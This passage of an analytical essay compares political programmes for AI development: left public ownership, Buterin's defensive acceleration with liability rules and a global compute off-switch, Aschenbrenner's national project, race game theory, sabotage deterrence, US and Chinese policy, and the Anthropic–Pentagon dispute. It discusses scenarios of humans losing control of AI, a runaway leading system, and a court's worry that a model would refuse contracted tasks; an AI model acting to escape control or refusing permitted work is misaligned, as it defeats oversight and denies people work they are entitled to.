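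A better answer is for the public to buy in early. A tenth of a company worth $200 billion costs $20 billion, but if the company grows to $2 trillion, the same stake costs $200 billion. The public could also secure a shorter working week and a basic income first, then speed up automation as they took effect. Supporters of this order would have to oppose faster automation until those measures were in place. Srnicek's remark about not wanting everything to go faster suggests he might accept this, but making full automation the first demand suggests he might not.

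### When the state is the owner

A government that nationalised an AI company would control the company's data centres and models and decide who may use them, and it would already command the police and the army. Furendal acknowledges that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership if the state were not democratic. Even in a democracy, officials could use AI to watch their opponents or run it for national advantage, and an election would be a weak check if it came only afterwards.

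The state would also profit from companies it was supposed to regulate. If a public fund owned a third of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the fund about $33 billion. Citizens who depended on the fund's dividends might oppose the rule too.

Supporters of public ownership can reply that private control is not democratic, since Meta's users cannot remove Zuckerberg the way voters can remove a government. They can also propose dividing ownership among several funds, cities, universities and cooperatives, overseen by courts and independent regulators. This would reduce the danger considerably, but it would also make the kind of central plan that Williams and Srnicek want harder to carry out, because each owner could refuse to take part.

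### Has the left neglected AI?

By 2025 some observers thought the left had stopped asking what to do with advanced AI. Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. An article in Transformer made a similar argument in early 2026, quoting four left-leaning magazines, including The Nation and n+1, that described chatbots as mere word predictors or machines that rearrange old text. The writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

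If AI could not do most people's jobs, public ownership would not bring a world without work. But predicting the next word describes how developers train a model, and does not settle what the model can do afterwards. Transformer also gives a sympathetic explanation for the scepticism from Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project. He says the technology industry lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production.

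Transformer's charge that the left neglects AI is too broad. Jacobin's *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability* called AI an urgent issue for socialists in June 2025, and argued that whether it helps workers "depends on who owns the robots". That year, Srnicek also published *Silicon Empires*, about the struggle between large companies and states to control AI. One Transformer reader complained that the publication quoted serious left-wing criticism and then treated it as a refusal to engage. The reader mentioned environmental damage and the unpaid use of people's work, which would both matter even if AI became extremely capable. Transformer is more convincing when it says that few people on the left have plans for AI that works well.

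Many on the left who have engaged with AI want public control of it but not necessarily rapid development. Senator Bernie Sanders warns that Congress is neglecting AI's dangers, and in December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres. Furendal would let citizens decide how fast AI should develop, and accepts that they might choose a rapid pace or object to the energy it would use. People who want a world with less work are not necessarily accelerationists either. Hester and Stronge complain that critics reduce post-work thinking to a few authors, such as Srnicek and Williams, and to the belief that information technology is accelerating.

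Suppose a publicly owned laboratory could automate a million office jobs within a year, with full incomes guaranteed for everyone affected, but citizens voted to wait ten years. Someone who wanted only public control would have what they wanted. Bastani and other left accelerationists would probably campaign to reverse the vote, even though their condition of public ownership had been met.

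## Can acceleration be steered towards defence and distributed power?

Left accelerationists want public ownership of AI, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, does not want any single company, state or international agency to hold that much power. He proposed an alternative, defensive accelerationism (d/acc), in his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that work without a central authority. The "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential.

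Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He thinks delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful, and he considers American drug regulators far too cautious. But he doesn't believe the pursuit of profit will lead to the right technologies. He argues that solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about climate change led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research. If he is right, societies can choose which technologies to speed up, though Land and supporters of u/acc doubt this.

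### Which technologies should come first?

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a post by a sympathetic reader, reduces d/acc to two questions. Does a technology help defence or offence, and can a small group use it or only a big one? The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Mainly helps attackers | Mainly helps defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A small group can use it | Cheap tools for engineering viruses | Air filters |
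| Only a large organisation can use it | Nuclear missiles | National missile defence |

Buterin would put money and effort first into defensive technologies such as air filters. In *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), he warns against pursuing either defence or distributed power without the other. Some of his allies want to spread AI as widely as possible, whatever people use it for. That might stop one group from ruling everyone, but where attacking is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. The same problem affects Verdon's plan to give everyone more compute. When defences are run centrally, a single mistake can affect everybody. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

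Buterin uses Switzerland to connect defence with freedom. Its cantons hold a great deal of power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and many people do not know who the president is. He attributes this to good political strategy and the mountains. When invasion is difficult, a small community can govern itself without submitting to a large army or a powerful protector. He contrasts Switzerland with the Eurasian steppe, where the open land favoured attackers.

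Switzerland's mountains explain its independence better than they explain its democracy. Afghanistan is mountainous too, and Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Good defences protect a community from outsiders, but they can also protect whoever dominates it from outside interference. The example also makes technology look somewhat safer than it is, because technology, unlike a mountain, can be used to attack a neighbour.

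### Three defences and who controls them

For biosecurity, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket testers detect it in breath or room air, buildings filter their air, and hospitals can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when their testers warn them, and this prevents 60% of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, it would be 1.92 and the outbreak would keep growing. Building owners and individuals would control most of these defences, so governments would have less need to order anyone to stay at home.

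His work on cybersecurity relies heavily on zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A website overrun by fake accounts could demand everyone's name and phone number, but it would then hold data that someone could steal or misuse. Modern passports contain a digital signature from the issuing government, so a user's phone can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the user has a valid passport from a certain country without revealing whose it is. The phone can also generate a code that is always the same for that passport on that website, so the site can block a second account. Users keep their own data and the site sets its own rules, but the government still decides who gets a passport and could issue false ones to its agents.

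Buterin's favourite example of a defence in public information is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers add corrections or context to posts. It favours notes that people with different politics find helpful. Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users rate two notes. On the left, 95 users approve of the first note and 52 approve of the second. On the right, 15 approve of the first and 50 approve of the second. The first note would win a simple vote by 110 to 102, but Community Notes would favour the second. The volunteers write and rate the notes, but X owns the system and can change it or turn it off, so this defence depends more on a single company than the other two do.

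### Why AI is a special case

Buterin thinks most people who feared new technologies in the past were wrong, but he regards AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake humans, unlike the printing press or the telephone. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he put the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction at 8% or 9%, down from the 10% he had given the year before.

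Buterin also fears what a few people could do with obedient AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but robot soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd. In 2023, OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar technology would let 500 people, or a board of five, control a country. The 80,000 Hours interviewer noted that both Andreessen and a social media account devoted to warning about extinction had shared the 2023 essay approvingly. Buterin explained that he takes the fear of a totalitarian world government as seriously as the fear of extinction.

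He hopes humans will eventually merge with AI. Developers would first build tools that people guide at every step, as an artist might pass a picture back and forth with an image editor. Brain-computer interfaces would then tighten the connection, and people might eventually move their minds onto computers. Otherwise, he argues, competition will favour groups that let AI decide, until humans are little more than pets. The scientist Michael Nielsen is less sure. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he points out that computers are far better than people at chess, yet humans still run the game and hold the world championship. However, chess fans choose to watch human players, and a company or an army may have no such reason to keep people in charge.

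### When one system can attack and defend

An air filter cannot be used to infect anybody, but an AI system that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. If it found 1,000 flaws in a hospital's computers and the staff fixed 99% of them, ten would remain, and an intruder might need only one. But the hospital could use the system before attackers had it, and a fixed flaw usually stays fixed. Whether the system helps defence depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act.

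Buterin admits that some technologies can serve both attack and defence. He compares defence to freedom, which people still find a useful principle even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce it. But the hard cases for freedom are mostly marginal, while those for defence include general-purpose AI models, the technology he worries about most. D/acc therefore offers clear guidance on ventilation, vaccines and secure software, but much less on whether a company should train a more capable model.

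Nielsen also wonders how defence trades off against innovation and creativity. If safety needed only extra filters, it would hinder them little. A rule that researchers may publish only results with no offensive use would hinder them far more, because researchers often cannot know in advance what a result will make possible.

### What if one developer pulls far ahead?

Distributed defences could also fail if one AI system became much stronger than all the others. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this could happen if more capable systems also improve faster, because the strongest system's proportional lead would then grow. If two systems both doubled in capability every year, that lead would stay the same.

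Suppose system A starts at 1.2 and system B at 1.0, and each one's growth rate equals its current level, so A grows by 120% in the first round and B by 100%. A's lead widens from 20% to 32% after one round, 60% after two and 143% after three. A sudden breakthrough would be worse, because whoever made it could use it to find the next breakthroughs before anyone else. Millions of people with well-secured laptops might have no defence against a system that far ahead.

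One popular answer is to have many competing AI systems that keep each other in check. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Its developers wanted no single program to run most of the network, but one called Prysm had a share of over 70%, and they got it below 45% only by deliberate effort. He also doubts that people would trust one international project to build superintelligence. In 2023 he ran small online polls asking whether people would prefer a single group to monopolise advanced AI for ten years or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine versions, and in seven by at least two to one. His followers are not a random sample, but many of them like technology, which makes the result more surprising.

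### Making someone pay for the harm

AI safety advocates argued that d/acc might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but not if AGI were three years away and superintelligence another three. Buterin found this the most convincing criticism, so in *d/acc: one year later* he considers what regulation he would support if the risk were high and only about five years were left.

Buterin distrusts rules that depend on today's technology. SB-1047, a California bill that he defended against some of its critics, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a very good model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their armed forces from AI rules, though he considers these the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

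His first proposal is legal liability, which would let victims sue for the damage AI causes. It could fall on three groups:

- **users**, who decide what to do with a system
- **deployers**, who offer it as a service
- **developers**, who build it.

Buterin prefers user liability because it gives people a reason to choose tools that follow their intentions over systems that act on their own. But many users could not pay for the damage they cause. If someone with $50,000 used a model to cause $500 million of damage, the victims could recover only 0.01% of their losses. He therefore also supports liability for deployers and developers, who have more money and strongly influence how safe a model is. He describes this as a kind of tax on control, under which a company may either release a system and give up control of it, or keep control and have to use some of it for the public good.

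He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals, laboratories and cloud companies a strong reason to improve their security. It would also mean suing some victims of the hack, and a small clinic might be unable to afford either the security or the damages. No form of liability works in the worst case, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

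### A switch for the world's data centres

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause", in which the world would prepare the means to cut available compute by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of urgent work could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

New industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a secure chip. The hardware would keep running only if the chip received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's.

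Buterin devotes much of his life to removing central points of control, but he defends a global off-switch because it would affect everyone equally and could do little else. Its holders could not use it to read anyone's data, direct anyone's research or exempt their friends. Laptops and phones would keep working, so nobody would need to put spy chips in homes. If somebody must limit AI, he prefers a limit that binds everyone. He thinks proposals for the United States to win the race and then impose limits on China would combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation.

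This is a good answer to the fear that one country would use the switch against its rivals. It is weaker against mistakes and blackmail, because each of the three bodies could stop the world's data centres by refusing to sign. If each had a 2% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 6%. Letting any two of the three keep the machines running would reduce that risk but make a necessary pause harder to start. Hospitals and banks that relied on AI data centres might suffer either way.

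The switch would also take years to install. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had the switch, those chips would make up 90% of the total after a little over three years and 99% after nearly seven, or sooner if owners retired old chips early. That is slow for someone worried about a five-year timeline. Buterin calls liability and the pause temporary stopgaps to gain time for better defences, since he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do anything a supercomputer can do now.

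His support for acceleration is conditional, because he is willing to turn off most of the world's AI hardware. He would prefer never to do that, and he still wants vaccines and secure software as fast as possible.

### Making technology spread

A pause would leave the same companies in charge when it ended. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Buterin discussed measures that would stop large organisations from keeping their advantages to themselves. One is mandatory diffusion, in which governments use the law to make technology spread. The European Union's requirement that new phones charge through a standard USB-C port is a mild example, because it stops manufacturers from using proprietary connectors to keep customers. A stronger rule might require a company to share designs or publish code.

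He also wants people to build products that plug into existing ones without the owner's permission, which Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability. An independent app could let people choose the order in which they see social media posts, even if the company running the network wants to set it. With AI, a similar tool could copy a user's conversations and settings from one company's assistant to another's, making it easier to switch. Companies can try to block such tools by changing their software or going to court, so the tools' makers would need legal protection.

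Diffusion can conflict with defence. If a model could help people make biological weapons, forcing its developer to share it would spread power but also make attacks easier. Publishing a model's weights carries the same danger. The safest things to subject to mandatory diffusion are therefore things like connectors, data formats and vaccine designs, but sharing these would do much less to reduce the lead of the biggest AI companies. Mandatory diffusion also still requires a central authority, because a government must be strong enough to make those companies obey.

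### Who pays for public defence?

Buterin says that maximising profit will not produce the right technologies, but Nielsen notes that Buterin does not really specify how markets should change. Nielsen adds that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. For example, if a school buys a $1,000 air filter that prevents $3,000 in illness costs, but only $500 of those costs would have been the school's, the town benefits overall while the school loses $500.

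In 2025, Buterin gave decentralised funding a large role in his plan. He had already helped to develop quadratic funding, in which donors give to projects and a central pot tops up the donations. To find a project's total, the organisers add up the square roots of the individual donations and square the result. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it is due only $100. The formula therefore favours projects with many donors over those with a few wealthy ones. But one person pretending to be 100 people could also get the $10,000, which is one reason Buterin cares about ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique person.

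Quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest, and little-known software that many other projects depend on gets almost nothing. Vitalik Buterin argues that people are bad at judging overall value, citing a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. His newer idea, deep funding, therefore asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Jurors answer a small random sample of the questions, and competing AI models estimate the rest. The models that agree best with the jurors get the most weight.

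These are methods for dividing money, but somebody still has to provide it. Cryptocurrency fortunes have paid for some of the work. Balvi, a fund that supports research on Covid and other airborne diseases, began with a windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021 and requires its projects to be open source. A tax could raise far more, but it would require the central authority that Buterin hopes to rely on less.

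### What people have built so far

In 2024, the startup investor Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had co-led the first AI Safety Summit the year before, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. According to 80,000 Hours, the programme covered participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company, and it then spent another 12 weeks helping founders prepare to raise money. 80,000 Hours was writing while applications were still open, so its account doesn't cover results. A programme like this suits products with paying customers, such as security software for banks, but does little for air filters in schools.

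D/acc has also brought together people from different fields. In November 2024, Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, held a day of d/acc talks on subjects from biodefence to brain technology. The day ended with *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a discussion between Buterin, Hanson and Dourado. Buterin was pleased that people from such different fields took an interest in each other's work. *The d/acc Market Map* (2026), an overview from the crypto funding organisation Gitcoin, lists systems already in use that fit the philosophy. A system can fit the philosophy even if people built it for other reasons and before anyone had heard of d/acc.

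Buterin's own January 2025 list of progress has the same problem. It includes open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, government identity systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, and a very good year for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Community Notes and Balvi were running before he coined the name. He does not estimate how many infections or cyberattacks any of these projects prevented. He acknowledges that private companies own the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and hardware. If that continues, people may become safer but depend on a few firms for protection.

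## Why do some want speed under national leadership?

Many American officials and strategists want the United States to have a lasting lead in AI, whereas Buterin does not want any country to have AI so powerful that the others cannot defend themselves against it. The officials and strategists support rapid development mainly because they fear that China will otherwise get ahead, but they disagree about how much of the work the government should run.

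Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government-led effort in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and published the series on 4 June 2024, according to Kannegieter (2024). In its last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he rejects both e/acc and calls for an indefinite pause. He calls e/acc's supporters "real stagnationists", arguing that they play down the risks of AI by assuming that it will never be much more than a clever chatbot.

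### Why Aschenbrenner thinks America must win

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. He thought that once AI systems could do AI research themselves, a small lead could quickly become a large one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. It might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

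The coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A country with better AI would still have to design, test and manufacture its weapons, which could use up much of a one-year lead. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas a nuclear power that expected to lose its arsenal might use it first.

Aschenbrenner warns against assuming that China is too far behind to compete. It can make chips good enough for AI, and in a decade it built roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has. It could also steal American companies' methods or model weights, so he wants much stricter security.

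He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months to study a worrying result and still be 18 months ahead. If it were two months ahead, the same delay would put it four months behind.

But a lead depends on relative speed. If the United States were two years ahead and both countries stopped for a year, it would still be two years ahead. The argument is therefore a reason to oppose an American pause that China ignores, but not a pause that both countries observe. Aschenbrenner dismisses a joint pause because he expects someone to break it. Hiding a few warheads made little difference during the Cold War, when each side had thousands, but a few months gained by a secret AI project might be decisive.

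Some people's support for rapid AI development depends on which country leads it. They would prefer slow development to fast development under Chinese control, so they can consistently support both rapid development at home and limits on selling chips to China.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will run some form of AGI project. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The government might contract with the companies, as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin for military aircraft, rather than own them.

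The state would direct the research and control military uses. Companies would supply the staff and computing. They would later sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a similar coalition of democracies.

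Aschenbrenner does not want a company's chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He trusts the state more because it has courts, elections and generals who can refuse illegal orders. Yet, like Buterin, he warns that obedient robot soldiers would protect a dictator from coups and revolts. They would also give democratic leaders less to fear, and could weaken the check that generals provide. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out the checks and balances. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) points out that the winner of an AI race might not remain stable at home.

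Aschenbrenner describes the project as inevitable and says he is mainly predicting it, not recommending it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that the government can keep its own data and applications secret without taking over the models they run on. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his prediction could help fulfil itself, because officials who expect a race will prepare for one and alarm their rivals. The political part of the prediction had not come true by May 2026, though some of its deadlines had not yet passed. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found no merger of companies, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, and found that export controls had loosened.

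In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The government would choose the goal and pay for the work, and companies would do much of the building.

Alexander Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, is more concerned with what engineers owe their country. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley wasted its talent on advertising and consumer apps, and say it has a duty to help defend the nation. They also want a new Manhattan Project for battlefield AI, in which private companies would build the weapons and elected governments would decide how to use them. Palantir would probably gain from such a programme, since it already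 sells software to the military.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, neither dominates and each gets 3 points. If only one races, it wins and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2 points on average. The American score comes first in each cell.

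| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both countries race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

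Now suppose that humans might lose control of AI, in which case both countries would lose 10 points, whoever built it. The risk is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do, because each skips more safety tests when the other is close behind. For simplicity, there is no risk if both are careful. A country that races alone now expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points.

| | China is careful | China races |
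|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| **US races** | 2.6, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Each country now prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful, but still prefers to race if it expects the other to race. With these numbers, the United States should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that China will be. Inspections that made cheating easier to detect could build enough trust to change the outcome, even if neither country changed its aims.

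If the risk when both countries race rose above 25%, a country would do better to be careful even if the other raced. But this is true only if one country slowing down reduces the risk. If one racing country were as dangerous as two, a country that slowed down alone would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Supporters of an American slowdown therefore need to explain how it would reduce the total risk, for example by giving researchers more time or making an agreement more likely.

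The countries may also disagree about the risk. If Chinese leaders thought that racing alone carried a 1% risk, they would expect about 3.9 points from it and would race against a careful United States. American leaders who thought the same would race against a careful China. The two tables roughly match the two sides of a disagreement that Amadori and colleagues describe. Some people expect the first country with superintelligence to control it and dominate everyone else, while others expect humanity to lose control of it.

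### Would a rival let America win?

The game leaves out a third choice, attacking the other country's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this their main objection to an American Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that China would try to stop the United States from building a decisive weapon. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, in a line that Amadori and colleagues quote.

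A country expecting that fate could steal secrets, corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the worst case, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Suppose that, in the game, sabotage forces both countries back to careful development but costs each 2 points. If the United States raced alone, China would sabotage it, and each would end up with 1 point. The United States would get 3 points by staying careful, so it would have no reason to race.

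They also want to keep dangerous AI and chips away from terrorists, and to make more chips in America. So they still want the country to be strong, but they don't want it to seek a monopoly on superintelligence.

The threat of sabotage deters a country only if its rival can see a dangerous project in time and stop it. MIRI has replied that the proposal needs clearer limits on what would provoke sabotage, set early enough for states to act. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas researchers might make the decisive advance inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Hendrycks has answered, correctly, that deterrence has always involved some uncertainty, but uncertainty could also lead a country to attack a harmless project or make its own harder to find. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for first strikes, which makes his plan riskier than his comparison with the Gulf War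 suggests.

### What Chinese documents say

Aschenbrenner assumes that China will eventually make an all-out effort to reach AGI. In July 2017, China's State Council issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Under the plan, the government leads by planning, funding, regulating and setting ethical rules, while companies have the main role in choosing technical approaches and product standards.

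The "AI Plus" policy issued by China's State Council in August 2025 focuses on using AI throughout the economy. It sets targets for the adoption of certain applications, including AI agents and smart devices, to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Meeting these adoption targets would not require superintelligence.

Openness has been official policy since 2017, when the plan made "open source" one of its four basic principles. AI Plus supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' records. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) presents open technology as a way to help developing countries.

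The government can favour openness and still keep control. The passage on open source in the 2017 plan also calls for civilian and military researchers to share their results. Generative AI services for the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" under rules in force since August 2023. People abroad can modify a Chinese open-weight model as they like, but a company offering it to the public in China must follow those rules.

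Public documents cannot rule out a secret superintelligence project. But a government that expected a few months' lead to decide who ruled the world would have good reason to stop its best companies from publishing their models' weights. Support for open models makes more sense if the aim is to win users, and the American government supports them too.

### Private companies with state support

The Trump administration wants companies to lead and the government to help them. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the July 2025 plan as a strategy for American "dominance", based on faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership abroad. The plan promises quicker permits for data centres, fewer regulatory obstacles, support for open-weight models and exports of American chips and software to allies. The administration has also opposed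 many state AI laws.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, has defined winning largely as market share. He wants the rest of the world to build on American chips and models instead of Chinese ones. In August 2025 he argued that fears of a sudden leap to superintelligence had been wrong, because several companies' models were improving at about the same rate. If he is right, no company is close to a decisive weapon and the government has little reason to take over. Pursuing market share also means selling chips widely, whereas Aschenbrenner would keep them in the United States.

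The two views also have different implications for safety reviews. A review before public release does little harm if winning means having the best AI for military research, because the company can keep working on the model meanwhile, but the delay could reduce sales if winning means having the most customers. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary model sharing because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, Newsday reported. The version he signed in June cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

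The government is still actively involved in AI. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, for its Genesis Mission, which insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) connects to the Action Plan. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Sacks says in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) that seven large technology companies, among others, promised that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices.

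| Proposal or policy | Left mainly to the state | Left mainly to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Direction of research, security and military use | Work under contract, and civilian products later |
| The commission's programme | The goal and the funding | Building the systems |
| Karp and Zamiska | Decisions about the use of force | Building military software |
| Trump administration | Permits, purchases, export support and voluntary testing | Research, releases and most safety decisions |
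| China's published policy | National targets, funding and content rules | Technical choices and products |

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits each company to four things:

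1. controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor who found a serious fault would report to the company's own board, and nobody outside the company could use the accord to stop a release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*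 (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that putting these steps into law might make sense later.

### Who decides what the military may do?

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested how far companies can limit a government that depends on them. The department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September it asked Anthropic to make Claude available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in a court petition that it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

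Anthropic was willing to work with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, Amodei said Claude was already in use for intelligence analysis and other important work. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but thought AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases. He also argued that existing AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance, according to DW, but the department would not let a supplier dictate how it used a product.

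Officials threatened both to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label the same day and sent Anthropic formal notices under two laws on 4 March.

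Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of them in March and ruled for the company on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. But she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.

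On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other notice by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling let the department keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but did not bar Anthropic from all government work.

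Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover any government contractor. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the security risk label has cost it billions of dollars in business. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

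Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, but it could not stop the military from using another company. By May 2026, eight AI companies had agreed to deploy their systems on the department's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). One company's refusal therefore limits the government only if others refuse too or cannot offer anything as good. In a single national project like the one Aschenbrenner expects, researchers could still resign, but no independent company would be left to refuse.

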